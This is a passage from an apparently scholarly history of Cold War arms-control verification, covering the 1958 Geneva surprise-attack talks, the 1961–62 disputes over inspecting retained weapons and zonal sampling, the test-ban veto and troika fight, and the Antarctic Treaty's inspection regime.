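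Only 12 of the 82 posts would therefore have been in the two countries with the most nuclear weapons. The six in the Soviet Union would have held 18 to 24 Western officers in total, fewer than the 30 or so people the test-ban experts wanted at a single land post.

Moscow had also changed its proposed locations for the posts since 1955. It now proposed railway junctions, large ports and main roads, but no longer airfields, so inspectors would not have regularly seen bombers.

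The paper combined the posts with the aerial zones in the table above. Its conditions were a reduction in foreign armies in Europe and a ban on nuclear weapons and other modern weapons of mass destruction in both parts of Germany. Bernhard Bechhoefer, the former State Department official, thought Moscow cared most about the German condition and would accept a small number of foreign inspectors in return for an assurance that West Germany would not become a nuclear power.

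Events outside the conference support him. Khrushchev demanded an end to the Western occupation of Berlin on 10 November, the day the conference opened. A formal Soviet note followed on 27 November, and the Soviet delegation presented its paper the next day. A NATO government reading the two documents together could easily conclude that Moscow was using the talks on surprise attack to reopen the question of Western troops in Germany.

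### How missiles shortened the warning

Control posts made most sense against an invasion like Germany's in 1941, which took weeks to prepare. They made less sense against the weapons that worried Washington most by 1958, which did not have to pass through a railway junction on the day of the attack.

| Means of attack | What an observer could notice beforehand | Where he would have to be | Time to reach the target |
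|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Troops and supplies moving for days or weeks | Railway junctions, ports, main roads | Days |
| Bombers | Crews arming and fuelling aircraft, tankers moving forward | Bomber bases | About nine hours from Moscow to New York |
| Early intercontinental missile | Crews spending many hours preparing a rocket on an open pad | The launch site | About half an hour |
| Submarine with missiles | The submarine leaving port, but not where it went | No practical place | Minutes, from close to the coast |

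A government had time to receive a report of a bomber attack, check it and launch its own aircraft. Once a missile was in flight, there was almost no time to respond, so an observer had to notice the preparations, which he could do only at the launch site. If he saw crews fuelling a rocket, he had to work out whether it was a drill. If he stopped reporting, his government had to decide within minutes whether his radio had failed or he had been arrested.

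Even this kind of warning was about to become less useful. Both countries were working on missiles that crews could launch within minutes, and an observer stationed beside one might have nothing to report until it left the ground. Inspectors would thus have needed closer access to the weapons, even though that access would have given less warning than before.

The Soviet posts still had some value. Soviet strategists assumed that an attacker who used nuclear weapons would have to follow up with large conventional forces, so a junction with no military traffic was reassuring. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, Eisenhower similarly said that even if the Soviets planned a massive surprise attack, they would have to prepare troops to move into the devastated areas, "and these we could see".

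Soviet officers were reconsidering how much surprise mattered. Stalin had taught that wars were decided by lasting factors, such as the strength and morale of armies, and that surprise mattered only briefly. According to the CIA (1959), a Colonel Sidorov argued in the newspaper *Soviet Fleet* on 11 December 1958, a week before the conference ended, that strategic surprise was now one of the lasting factors. No Soviet publication repeated his argument. But articles in *Soviet Fleet* and *Izvestia* had called the intercontinental missile a weapon of surprise as early as August 1957, so ignorance can hardly explain why the Soviet delegation left missiles out.

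### The American delegate who changed his mind

Kistiakowsky came home doubting the papers his delegation had presented. According to the State Department record, he told Eisenhower that inspection would reveal where American striking forces were, how ready they were and how the United States protected them. He said that if the system then failed to give warning, the Soviet Union would gain a great advantage. He thought the danger was especially serious with ballistic missiles and supersonic aircraft, and he saw no way to monitor missile-carrying submarines.

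Kistiakowsky's argument was close to the Soviet objection to Open Skies. He was speaking in private and had no reason to help Soviet propaganda, which makes him a much better witness for it than Kuznetsov. However, he wasn't saying that Moscow had refused inspection for this reason.

He reported that the delegation's scientists and military men had both come to favour combining inspection with limits on weapons. A treaty might restrict the number of bombers in the air at one time, the total number of missiles and the number of submarines on station. Inspectors would then not have to give warning within minutes. If each side were allowed 100 missiles, for example, and one began building another 50, inspectors would have months to detect it.

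In the record of the meeting, he wants both limits and inspectors. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III* overstates his position by describing his solution as nuclear disarmament in place of inspection.

Eisenhower replied that, apart from his 1955 proposal for aerial inspection, he had "never been wedded to the concept of inspection against surprise attack". He still wanted an inspection system for nuclear tests, because if one system worked, the two countries might go on to another. Given Kistiakowsky's doubts, Washington might have withdrawn the Western papers if Moscow had accepted them, but nothing in the conversation suggests that it had presented them hoping for a refusal.

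### Why the conference failed

The talks stopped on 18 December. According to The Press' *Conference at Geneva* (1958), Kuznetsov told reporters that the West had turned the conference "into a means of preparing a surprise attack" and wanted control posts on Soviet soil to gather military information. His own delegation had offered six such posts three weeks earlier, so he must have been objecting to what else the West wanted to see.

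The Eastern side wanted to continue over Christmas, then proposed resuming on 5 January. The West would not fix a date. On 10 January the Soviet government suggested 15 January. Sobolev (1959), in *Question of Measures to Prevent Surprise Attack*, asked the UN to circulate this proposal on 16 January, a day after the suggested date. By then Moscow was presumably more interested in showing that the West had refused than in finding a date, and the conference never resumed.

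The immediate cause of the conference's failure was the Soviet demand to link inspection to disarmament, which kept the delegations deadlocked over the agenda from the first day. The demand is harder to dismiss as an excuse because American officials had reached a similar conclusion. According to the State Department, an interagency study found in September 1958 that an effective safeguard would require inspectors to monitor an agreed limit on bomber readiness. Yet a summary in the department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* shows that the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the readiness, location and level of forces kept out of the talks. The American delegation went to Geneva with papers on inspection but no limits to offer.

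Kistiakowsky wanted to restrict the weapons that could deliver a surprise attack, but the Soviet conditions concerned foreign troops and German territory. Meeting them would have left every intercontinental missile and bomber where it was, and would have weakened NATO's position in Germany even if the inspectors never arrived. The general Soviet argument for linking inspection to arms limits was therefore stronger than the case for the particular measures Moscow proposed.

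Secrecy best explains the omission of missiles. Soviet delegates told the Americans that long-range missiles were a special area and not open to discussion. Kistiakowsky inferred from the importance they attached to these weapons that the Soviet Union already had an operational long-range missile force, although this contradicted the best American intelligence estimates. He was wrong, as the first R-7 went on duty at Plesetsk about a year later. A Western observer at the site in 1958 would have seen that the force was not yet operational. Refusing to discuss missiles hid this at least as well as Khrushchev's boasts did.

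Western preparation was poor. Dulles had first asked the president's science advisers about surprise attack in June, and they held two days of preliminary discussions. According to the CIA's *Participation in Geneva Surprise Attack Discussions* (1959), the delegation's missile group was still sending Wiesner its comments on a surprise-attack exercise on 15 December, three days before the talks ended. Kistiakowsky complained that all the work so far had been on paper. He had also noticed that the Soviet delegates saw the weak points in Western proposals at once, even though they had brought no scientists. He attributed this to a strong Soviet group that had studied disarmament since the war. In *Letter From Killian to Herter*, Killian later cited the experience as a reason for more serious technical studies.

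American officials had studied the monitoring of nuclear tests more than any other part of arms limitation, according to another State Department document. The test-ban experts also had an easier assignment, because they could ask how small an explosion a seismograph would detect. Experts on surprise attack first had to decide which kind of attack they were trying to detect. Soviet generals worried about an army assembling in West Germany, while American scientists worried about missiles, and they could not settle this disagreement by measurement.

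Better preparation might have shown the Americans earlier that inspection alone was risky for them too. But it probably would not have produced an agreement with Moscow, because the Americans would then have needed permission to discuss limits on their own forces, which the Joint Chiefs opposed.

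## Checking what was destroyed or what remained, 1961–62

George Kistiakowsky returned from Geneva in 1958 wanting inspectors to check limits on weapons, because they could spend months on a count but would have only minutes to assess a warning of attack. In 1961 the American and Soviet governments found that they disagreed about what checking a limit involved. The Soviet Union would let inspectors watch it destroy weapons, but the United States also wanted them to establish how many weapons the Soviet Union had left.

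### Eight principles

John McCloy and Valerian Zorin negotiated in Washington in June 1961, in Moscow in July and in New York from 6 to 19 September. Between the last two rounds, East Germany began building the Berlin Wall and the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. US Secretary of State Dean Rusk sent the delegation new instructions in *Telegram 428 to USUN, September 2*. He wanted the talks to continue because they made the United States look reasonable, but thought that under the circumstances an agreement on principles would be "a sham rather than reality".

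The two sides agreed on eight principles anyway. The Soviet and American ambassadors sent the *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (Zorin and Stevenson, 1961) to the UN General Assembly on 20 September. It made general and complete disarmament the goal. States would disarm in stages, and no stage could begin until they had carried out and verified the one before. No state was to gain a military advantage at any stage.

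Under the sixth principle, inspectors would have unrestricted access, without veto, to all places "as necessary for the purpose of effective verification". The wording was American, and Rusk's draft of 2 September has almost the same sentence, so Zorin accepted on paper what Washington had been asking for.

The access this required depended on what the inspectors were verifying. The same paragraph tied the extent of control to the "disarmament measures being carried out in each stage". Inspectors could verify the scrapping of 300 missiles by visiting only the scrapyard, but to verify a ceiling of 700 they might need to enter any building large enough to hide a missile.

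### The missing sentence

The American draft had included a sentence to settle this, under which inspectors would check the agreed reductions and also make sure that "retained armed forces and armaments do not exceed agreed levels at any stage". Zorin gave the Soviet view on 14 September, the day McCloy handed him the draft. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, September 14, between McCloy and Zorin* (1961), he wanted strict control of every step, but said that control beyond disarmament measures became intelligence collection. McCloy acknowledged that the inspection he proposed could cause problems for both countries, but saw no good reason for the United States not to demand it.

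By 18 September Zorin had accepted the whole American text except that sentence. In *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, McCloy and Arthur Dean, a New York lawyer who also led the American delegation at the test ban talks, advised President Kennedy to drop it. They argued that refusing an agreement over one sentence would make the United States seem to be looking for a pretext. They also thought that signing would break the Soviet monopoly on general and complete disarmament and give the idea "a distinctly American twist".

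They proposed to protect the American position in other ways. McCloy would restate the demand in a letter to Zorin, the delegation would file a memorandum with the United Nations, and the new American disarmament plan would repeat it. They also wanted officials to tell the press that disarmament was not imminent. Rusk told the White House the next day that he could live with this.

McCloy and Zorin exchanged letters on 20 September. McCloy restated the missing sentence, and Zorin replied that the Soviet Union favoured the strictest control over disarmament but was "resolutely opposed to the establishment of control over armaments". The cable shows that the Soviet side had already agreed to leave the question for later, without prejudice to either position. SIPRI writes that McCloy raised his condition as soon as the two sides had signed the statement, which makes it sound like an American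 afterthought.

The missing sentence was probably not one of Nogee's jokers, terms included to make the other side reject a proposal. The Americans may have added it late, since Rusk's draft of 2 September, parts of which are illegible, does not seem to contain it. But they removed it when it was the only obstacle left, though they knew that the agreement this saved was worth little.

Kokeyev and Androsov credit the joint statement with smoothing out the two countries' differences over control, which is generous, given the letters. Lawrence Finkelstein, vice-president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was more sceptical in *Arms inspection* (1962). He thought there was little to gain from measuring how close the two sides had come, because the differences that mattered were in the wording they had not reconciled or in what they had left unsaid.

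### Three hundred missiles destroyed

Suppose a treaty requires each side to cut its missiles by 30 percent. One government declares 1,000 missiles but has 1,400. It brings 300 to an agreed site, where foreign inspectors count them and watch workers cut them up. The inspectors report truthfully that the government has destroyed 300 missiles.

The treaty allows the government 700 missiles, but it has 1,100. If its rival started with 1,000 and was honest, the government that cheated now has 57 percent more missiles than its rival, although each has destroyed the same number in front of witnesses. The cheating government can also choose to destroy its oldest missiles.

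Watching the destruction more closely would not help, because the declared number was false. Andrei Gromyko, by then the foreign minister, conceded part of the problem when he presented the Soviet draft treaty in March 1962. Finkelstein quotes him as saying that he wanted guarantees that nobody could secretly produce weapons once disarmament had begun, and that he did not expect other countries to take Moscow at its word. Inspectors in the missile factories could have provided such a guarantee, but they would not have found the 400 extra missiles, which had left the factory before the treaty began.

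Production records might have revealed them, but a government that lies about its missiles can also falsify its records.

The Americans were therefore right that a limit means little unless somebody checks what remains. An honest government that had destroyed 300 missiles and had exactly 700 left could prove it only by showing inspectors all 700 and letting them search everywhere else, because inspectors cannot confirm that a forest contains no missiles without looking there. But by the end of the search, the other side would have a list of every missile base in the country.

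That list would have been especially dangerous for the Soviet Union in 1961. In September, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had at most 25 intercontinental launchers. A 30 percent cut from 25 would have left 17 or 18, and the United States would still have had thousands of warheads to aim at them.

### The two drafts of 1962

The Soviet draft treaty of 15 March 1962 avoided part of the problem by proposing much larger cuts. In the first stage, states would have destroyed all their missiles, bombers and other means of delivering nuclear weapons, and closed their foreign bases. Inspectors would have watched the destruction and checked that factories had stopped making the weapons.

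If no missiles are permitted, any missile inspectors find is a violation. They don't have to count retained missiles, and an honest government has no missile positions to protect. But inspectors would still have had to look for hidden missiles, and the Soviet draft did not give them unrestricted access to the country until disarmament was complete. In the meantime, a government with 400 secret missiles might have been the only one able to deliver a nuclear weapon.

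The American outline of 18 April 1962 proposed the 30 percent cut. Finkelstein explains that it covered both conventional and nuclear weapons. The United States had more nuclear weapons and would have given up more of them, while the Soviet Union would have given up more conventional ones. Washington considered this the fairest method, but each side would have kept its lead. The Soviet Union would have stayed behind in long-range missiles and had to show inspectors where its remaining ones were.

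Moscow revised its draft twice that year. In July it accepted a 30 percent cut in conventional weapons for the first stage. This brought the Soviet and American figures closer, but again raised McCloy's question of whether inspectors could check the tanks and artillery that remained as well as those destroyed.

In September 1962 Gromyko offered to let the United States and the Soviet Union each keep a small, agreed number of missiles until the end of the second stage. The West had argued that nobody would give up every missile at once while others might be hiding some, and keeping a few on each side would have provided some insurance. But Moscow now had to explain how anybody would verify the number kept. In 1963 it said that inspectors could watch the missiles at their launching pads.

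The new offer was a considerable change from what Khrushchev had told McCloy in July 1961, when he ruled out any access to launch pads while the United States kept bases abroad. Under it, inspectors would have arrived at the pads after those bases had closed and the American bombers were gone.

### Inspecting a sample

The American outline suggested zonal inspection, a way to check retained weapons without exposing all of them at once. The approach is associated with Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor.

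Each country would divide its territory into zones and declare how many weapons it had in each, without saying where. After the other side chose a zone, the inspected government would give the exact positions of the weapons there, and inspectors would search the zone from the ground and the air to check the count. As disarmament went on, they would inspect more zones until they had covered the whole country. Zones already inspected would stay open to them.

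The method works because a government that wants to lie must commit to a number for every zone before it knows which one the inspectors will search. Once they have chosen a zone, the inspectors must also watch its borders so that nobody can drive undeclared missiles out.

In the example, an honest government could have 700 permitted missiles, with 70 in each of ten zones. A cheating government has the same 700, plus 400 hidden ones. If it hides the 400 in two zones and inspectors choose three zones at random, the chance that they miss both is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47 percent, which leaves about a 53 percent chance of catching it. The table assumes that inspectors find everything in a zone they search.

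| Zones inspected | Chance of detection if all 400 are in one zone | If they are in two zones | If they are in four zones | Permitted missiles whose positions become known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 40% | 70 |
| 2 | 20% | 38% | 67% | 140 |
| 3 | 30% | 53% | 83% | 210 |
| 5 | 50% | 78% | 98% | 350 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 700 |

If the hidden missiles are in four zones, inspectors who search three zones have an 83 percent chance of finding some, and they do not learn where 490 of the permitted missiles are. This is much safer for an honest government than a search of the whole country.

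A government that cheated carefully would hide all 400 missiles in one zone. The chance of detection would then rise only in proportion to the share of permitted missiles whose positions inspectors learned, so a 50 percent chance would require learning the positions of half of them. A government might still not risk the treaty on a 50 percent chance of being caught, especially since inspectors would eventually reach every zone. Hiding 400 missiles in one region would also be harder than hiding 40.

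Finkelstein compared inspection to a fishing net. Governments could insist on a fine mesh that caught nearly every violation, or accept a coarse one that caught only violations large enough to upset the balance of forces. He thought elaborate inspection probably could not be negotiated in the near future, so progress might depend on whether governments would tolerate a wide margin of error. Sampling gave them a way to work within that margin, at least in the early stages.

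### Why Moscow still objected

The Soviet delegation rejected zonal inspection as another form of control over armaments. It was right, since inspectors would have counted the weapons a state was keeping. Inspecting zone by zone would have exposed less, and more slowly, than inspecting the whole country at once, but the exposure would have been irreversible. If the treaty had collapsed after three zones, the Americans would have kept what they had learned about all three.

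Sampling also protects a large, scattered force much better than a small, concentrated one. The table spreads 700 missiles evenly over ten zones, but the first operational Soviet intercontinental missiles were all at Plesetsk, and one launch site could not have been divided among ten zones. Choosing one zone at random would have had a 10 percent chance of exposing the entire force, and choosing three a 30 percent chance. As with Open Skies, Soviet planners would have learned less that was new from an equal sample of American territory.

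American satellites were weakening this objection. By 1962 they were photographing Soviet launch sites without permission, so Washington already knew some of the positions that inspectors would have confirmed. In June of that year the Soviet Union proposed that the United Nations declare gathering intelligence by satellite incompatible with the peaceful use of space, so it evidently still thought it had something to protect.

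Finkelstein suggests that both governments may have found it easier to quarrel about inspection than to bargain seriously over which weapons to cut, because such bargaining would have revealed what each side was most worried about. He offers no documents for this, but the American and Soviet drafts were so far apart on first-stage cuts that even a perfect inspection scheme would not have produced a treaty in 1962.

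### Espionage or secrecy

This dispute supports the espionage argument better than the secrecy argument. Zorin accepted inspection of weapons a state was destroying but not of weapons it could still use or lose, which is the distinction the espionage argument implies. Moscow also changed its position when the danger changed. It would not let inspectors near its missiles while the United States kept 70 percent of a much larger force, but it later offered to let them watch a few retained missiles when the Americans would have had equally few. A government that was secretive on principle would have had no reason to distinguish between the two cases. Neither offer was carried out, though, and Moscow never had to open a launching pad to inspectors.

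The Soviet Union's wish to hide how few missiles it had is also a weak explanation after Gilpatric's speech of October 1961. Inspectors of retained weapons could still have revealed the missiles' exact positions and readiness.

Secrecy explains two Soviet positions better than fear of targeting does. Zorin's rule covered all armaments, including tanks, and a count of tanks would not have let anyone destroy the Soviet army in a surprise attack. Moscow also rejected zonal inspection outright instead of bargaining for fewer or smaller zones, although it was bargaining over the number of inspections under a test ban. If targeting had been its only worry, a smaller sample would have reduced the danger.

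Even with a smaller sample, inspectors would have been just as intrusive inside the zone they chose. A tenth of the Soviet Union was about four times the size of France, and foreigners would have been free to travel around it looking for weapons. Rusk told the Geneva conference in 1962 that "secrecy and disarmament are fundamentally incompatible". Finkelstein agreed but pointed out that the West was asking Soviet leaders to change their whole system of government for the sake of disarmament, and he was not surprised that they were in no hurry.

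## The veto, the troika and control of the inspectors

The joint statement of September 1961 promised inspectors access "without veto", but Soviet negotiators at the Geneva test ban talks had spent much of the previous three years seeking a veto over nearly everything inspectors might do. They had already agreed to let some foreigners in and were arguing about who would direct them. If Moscow mainly feared inspectors it could not restrain, it should have made concessions when the West offered it more influence over them.

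### Outvoted at the United Nations

Soviet diplomats complained that an international inspectorate would in effect be a Western one, because the West had the votes. They were right about the votes in the early years of the United Nations. Moscow lost in the General Assembly by 40 to 6 on atomic energy in 1948 and by 56 to 7 on inspection in 1955. It could reliably block a decision only in the Security Council, where it had the veto that Baruch had attacked. Jacobson and Stein (1966) report in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a history of the test ban talks, that the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, also objected to the mostly Western staffs of the big international organizations.

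By 1960 many former colonies had joined the United Nations, and the West could no longer count on winning votes in the General Assembly. That autumn the Assembly voted 72 to 0, with 5 abstentions, to ask the nuclear powers to continue their voluntary pause in testing. The Soviet Union voted in favour and the United States abstained. But Moscow could still lose badly on inspection. In 1961 the Assembly voted 71 to 11, with 15 abstentions, for a test ban "under effective international control", and only the Soviet bloc and Cuba voted against. Moscow had just resumed testing, which probably weakened its position.

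### The veto list of January 1959

The Western plan of late 1958 called for an administrator, supervised by a control commission, to run the network of posts that the Geneva experts had designed that summer. Each post needed 61 people, including support staff, so the posts alone would have employed about 10,000. The whole UN Secretariat then had a little over 4,000. Inspectors would have gone automatically to any tremor that met agreed technical criteria, and a government that kept them out would have broken the treaty.

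The Soviet plan had no administrator. The commission could make important decisions only if the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain all agreed. If they disagreed about an inspection, it could only inform the other parties and the Security Council. Tsarapkin usually explained that the two sides would control each other. He wanted each to watch the other, with no independent body judging both.

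On 30 January 1959 Tsarapkin submitted a list of seven kinds of decision that would need the consent of all three powers. Less than four weeks earlier, the Americans had announced that underground explosions were harder to identify than experts had thought. They now expected at least ten times as many unidentified earthquakes the size of a five-kiloton explosion as before. Tsarapkin accused them of looking for an excuse to send ten times as many inspection teams. Jacobson and Stein think that Moscow might have submitted the list anyway, but that the new figures gave it another reason to.

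| Decision Moscow wanted to be able to veto | How far the two sides got by the end of 1960 |
|---|---|
| Amending the treaty | The West agreed |
| Accusing a state of a violation | Moscow gave this up when the West agreed that the organization would make no accusations |
| Appointing the administrator and senior staff | The West agreed on the administrator; Moscow offered to give up the rest in return for its staffing formula |
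| Sending inspectors and acting on their findings | Moscow offered to give this up in return for a fixed number of inspections a year |
| Changing the detection methods | The two sides agreed to treat changes as treaty amendments |
| Choosing sites for posts and routes for flights | The West gave the host government a say, but it had to offer an acceptable alternative; Moscow accepted this for posts but not for flights |
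| The budget and administration | The two sides still disagreed about the budget |

The offer on inspections was the most important. Under an annual quota, Moscow would have known how many visits to expect but could not have refused a particular one. The offer is good evidence that Moscow could accept inspection without a veto if it had some other limit on the inspectors, although the limit it wanted was very low.

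The argument over the budget was also about control, since inspectors could not travel without money. The West wanted the seven-member commission to approve budgets by a two-thirds majority, or five votes. It proposed three Western members, two Eastern and two neutral, so the West and the neutrals together could have outvoted Moscow. Moscow wanted three Western members, three Eastern and one neutral, which would have limited the West to four votes at most and allowed the Soviet bloc to block any budget.

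Early in 1959 Secretary of State Dulles thought Moscow's veto demand was the best issue on which to leave the talks, according to the State Department's summary of its records. He put the chance that Moscow would accept adequate controls at less than one in a hundred. But President Eisenhower still wanted a comprehensive ban. In April the new secretary of state, Christian Herter, told the delegation to agree to one if Moscow dropped the veto and accepted enough inspections.

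### The nationality of the staff

The two sides began even further apart on who would work at the control posts. Moscow wanted Soviet citizens to fill all 30 or so technical jobs at a post on Soviet soil, with one or two foreign "controllers" watching them. The West wanted no Soviet citizens in those jobs, arguing that local staff would be torn between the organization and their government, and might muffle or fake a seismic signal.

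While James Wadsworth, the American delegate, was telling the conference that nobody could make tamper-proof instruments, an American scientific panel recommended unmanned stations, and American scientists were saying that such instruments could be made. Tsarapkin exploited the contradiction.

In the first half of 1959 Moscow raised the number of foreigners it would accept at each post to four or five, and the West agreed to a few local staff. In July the West suggested dividing the jobs into thirds, so that a post with 30 specialists would have ten from the Soviet Union, ten from the United States or Britain, and ten from other countries. Tsarapkin asked who would choose the last ten. If the administrator took them all from NATO countries, 20 of the 30 would be Western.

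In December Moscow accepted the division into thirds, provided that Western allies, Soviet allies and neutrals shared the last third equally. Britain later offered an equal balance between the two sides' interests, but the West would not accept fixed shares. Moscow also insisted that the head of the post be a local citizen, while the West insisted on a foreigner.

Still, Moscow won some control over individual inspectors. Under an annex that the delegations approved in October 1960, the administrator had to tell a government whom he planned to send, and the government could comment. If the government thought that someone already in the country had abused his privileges, it could require the administrator to replace that person at once.

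### From the Congo to Geneva

Moscow had accepted a single administrator in December 1958, after the British delegate assured it that the administrator could not order an inspection on his own. Both sides expected him to come from a neutral country. In July 1960 they agreed that he should have five deputies, one neutral and two from each side, but they did not agree on who would appoint them.

That same month UN troops arrived in the Congo, which had just become independent from Belgium. The army had mutinied, Belgian troops had returned and the mining province of Katanga had seceded. Moscow voted for the UN operation, expecting it to help the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba. But Dag Hammarskjöld, the secretary-general, refused to use the troops to end the secession, and Lumumba turned to Moscow for aircraft. In September the Congolese president dismissed Lumumba. Andrew Cordier, an American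 who was then the senior UN official in the capital, closed the airports and the radio station. This hurt Lumumba most, because he could no longer fly in loyal soldiers or broadcast an appeal for support.

On 23 September 1960 Khrushchev told the General Assembly to abolish Hammarskjöld's post. He wanted three officials instead, one each from the Western, socialist and neutral states, who would act only by agreement. People soon called the scheme the troika, after the Russian carriage drawn by three horses.

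The Congo crisis gave Moscow a serious argument that a veto in the Security Council was not enough. The Soviet veto had not stopped an American UN official from closing an airport there, which showed how much the people carrying out the Council's decisions could do on the spot.

Tsarapkin introduced the troika proposal in Geneva on 21 March 1961, before the new American delegate, Arthur Dean, had presented President Kennedy's proposals. Citing the Congo, he demanded that a council of three replace the administrator. On 10 April Khrushchev explained the demand to the American columnist Walter Lippmann, who was visiting him on the Black Sea, by saying that there were neutral countries but no neutral men.

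### How one administrator could stop an inspection

Tsarapkin never explained how the council would vote, saying only that its members would "act in agreement". Western governments took this to mean unanimity. Robert Menzies, in *Statement by the Prime Minister*, told Australians that each of the three would have a veto. An inspection in the Urals might have failed like this:

1. Several control posts record a tremor and send their readings to the organization's headquarters in Vienna.
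2. Analysts there can't tell whether it was an earthquake, and the United States asks to use one of its annual inspections.
3. A single administrator would now send a team. With a council, all three administrators have to approve it.
4. The Soviet administrator says that the readings are too poor, or objects to a member of the team. He doesn't have to claim that there was no explosion.
5. The other two can't outvote him, so the team waits while the aftershocks that would have helped it find the site die away.

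The United States would then have had a suspicion but no proof. According to Jacobson and Stein, Western officials especially feared this because their main response to a violation was to resume testing, and they thought they needed incontestable evidence to do that.

In 1959 Moscow had offered to give up its veto over inspections in exchange for a quota. The council would also have undone that offer, because its Soviet administrator could have refused every inspection in the quota.

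Western governments objected that the troika would let an inspected state judge itself. In a memorandum of April 1961, reproduced in the State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation*, John McCloy wrote that the council would in effect nullify independent inspection. He also worried that Moscow would demand the same arrangement for general disarmament and use it to attack the United Nations. The troika would have treated the two sides equally, since a Western administrator could have kept inspectors out of the Nevada test site, but inspections that either side could block would not have reassured the other.

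In *Supnu 1428 from Geneva, March 24*, Dean planned to answer that Moscow didn't need the troika because the West was offering it parity in the commission, with four Western members, four Eastern and three neutral. The West also offered all three nuclear powers a veto over the total budget. Tsarapkin accepted the new commission in April, but he still wanted a veto over each section of the budget and would not give up the council. Parity didn't fully answer the point about the Congo, because the commission would have set policy while the administrator's staff did the daily work.

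### Vienna and the end of the demand

Kennedy and Khrushchev discussed the troika in Vienna in June 1961. According to Kennedy's account in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Khrushchev again said nobody was neutral and that control under such circumstances was a form of espionage. Khrushchev wanted to merge the test ban talks with the talks on general disarmament. Kennedy disagreed and concluded that Moscow had lost interest in a test ban, perhaps because of Chinese pressure.

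Khrushchev also handed over a note implying that Moscow would drop the troika if the two sides settled a test ban and general disarmament together. This is hard to reconcile with what he had told Lippmann, since disarmament would not make anyone neutral. The position makes more sense if he thought a biased inspector would do little harm in a country with no weapons left to hide.

On 30 August the West made one more offer, under which any seven of the commission's eleven members could dismiss the administrator. The four Eastern members and the three neutrals could therefore have removed him without any Western votes. The conference never discussed the offer. That evening Moscow announced that it would resume nuclear tests, and it conducted the first on 1 September.

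The troika disappeared from the test ban talks without a compromise. On 28 November the Soviet Union proposed a treaty that relied on each country's own detection equipment, so a council would have had nothing to administer. Time's *Foreign Relations* describes the draft as four paragraphs long, with no provision for inspection. Moscow had already given way at the United Nations, where it accepted U Thant, a Burmese diplomat, as sole acting secretary-general in November, after Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September.

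### A real fear or a way to end the talks

The timing suggests that Tsarapkin's demand for the council was a pretext. Experts estimated that the autumn tests had taken at least six months to prepare, and more likely a year or longer, so preparations were almost certainly under way when he made the demand in March, although the leadership could have put off its final decision until the summer. In April, McCloy thought Moscow wanted to drag out the talks until it could merge them with the disarmament negotiations.

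Dean was less sure. Three days after the demand, he cabled Washington five possible explanations, which he called purely speculative. The Soviets might want the Americans to walk out and take the blame, or might want an excuse to walk out themselves. They might be stalling to get better terms on inspections, or trying to avoid a precedent for general disarmament. Or they might be uncomfortable accepting one administrator in Geneva while attacking the single secretary-general in New York.

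Moscow's distrust of powerful international officials predated the troika proposal it brought to Geneva in March 1961. It had tried to limit the administrator since 1958, and it had attacked Hammarskjöld six months before making the proposal. But the Geneva conference went on meeting until December 1960, and in October the Soviet delegation approved the annex on privileges, which assumed a single administrator. If the Congo crisis had convinced Moscow that it could not trust one, it could have said so that autumn. The distrust was probably real, but in March 1961 Moscow also found it a convenient way to stall.

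Moscow's next actions support this. In April 1962 eight non-aligned countries proposed a commission of scientists, possibly from neutral states, to assess suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union accepted the idea as a basis for talks, a year after Khrushchev had said that there were no neutral men. It read the proposal as letting the scientists visit a site only if the host government invited them. Early in 1963 Moscow again offered three inspections a year, as The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported. It could evidently accept neutral experts if it controlled their visits, and foreign inspectors if the visits were few.

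## Inspections Moscow accepted before Gorbachev

The physicist Allan Krass reports in SIPRI's study of verification that 20 of 22 American proposals (91 percent) and 6 of 9 Soviet ones (67 percent) included intrusive monitoring. The two governments also made four intrusive proposals jointly. Only half of the American proposals included a non-intrusive method, while the Soviet ones included intrusive and non-intrusive methods in roughly equal measure.

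The gap between 91 and 67 percent depends on just five proposals that had no intrusive measures, two of them American and three Soviet. If those five were distributed at random among all 31 proposals, three or more would be Soviet about 13 percent of the time. Washington made more than twice as many proposals as Moscow, which is a more striking difference.

Krass also warns that both governments made some of these proposals expecting a refusal. If three of the six intrusive Soviet proposals and ten of the twenty American ones were insincere, the shares without them would be 50 and 83 percent, but nobody knows how many to remove. The count shows what each government was willing to ask for in public, but it is little evidence of which inspectors either would have admitted.

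Signed agreements are better evidence, because a government that signs one may have to admit inspectors. Before 1985 the Soviet Union signed several agreements that provided for inspection and made serious offers of others.

### Antarctica

The Soviet Union was one of twelve governments that signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. The treaty banned military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and all nuclear explosions on the continent. Article VII let each of the twelve appoint its own citizens as observers, with complete freedom of access to every part of Antarctica at any time. They could enter any station, examine its equipment, and board ships and aircraft that were loading or unloading there. Governments could also observe any area from the air at any time. Moscow had thus accepted, for one continent, something close to the Open Skies proposal it had rejected for its own territory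 four years earlier.

Each government had to announce its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel or equipment it sent to support research, so observers knew what they should find. Under Article VIII of *The Antarctic Treaty*, an observer was subject only to his own country's jurisdiction. The head of a Soviet station could not turn an American observer away or have him arrested for what he saw.

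Under the treaty, each government sent its own people to inspect the others' stations. The treaty created no control organ, so there was no international staff for the West to dominate and no majority that could outvote Moscow.

Moscow also had no weapons in Antarctica to hide, and the land wasn't Soviet. Seven governments claimed parts of the continent, but the Soviet Union had never recognized any of the claims, according to the National Academies Press' *Juridical Nature of the 1959 Treaty System*. Its stations at Mirny and Vostok stood on land claimed by Australia, an American ally. The treaty suspended the dispute over ownership, so Soviet scientists could stay without anyone's permission.

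The historian Peter Beck, in *Fifty years on*, argues that the great powers had little wish to put weapons in Antarctica but wanted to stop their rivals from doing so. In October 1959 the *New York Times* warned that the Russians might build launching pads there and blackmail the Southern Hemisphere. Soviet writers worried in similar terms about "western imperialists". Inspection gave both sides some protection against a danger that was still mostly imaginary.

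The Soviet Union also gained an equal place in running Antarctica. Paul Berkman writes, in the same set of anniversary essays as Beck, that Eisenhower had to overrule his Joint Chiefs of Staff to include the Soviets in the preparatory talks.

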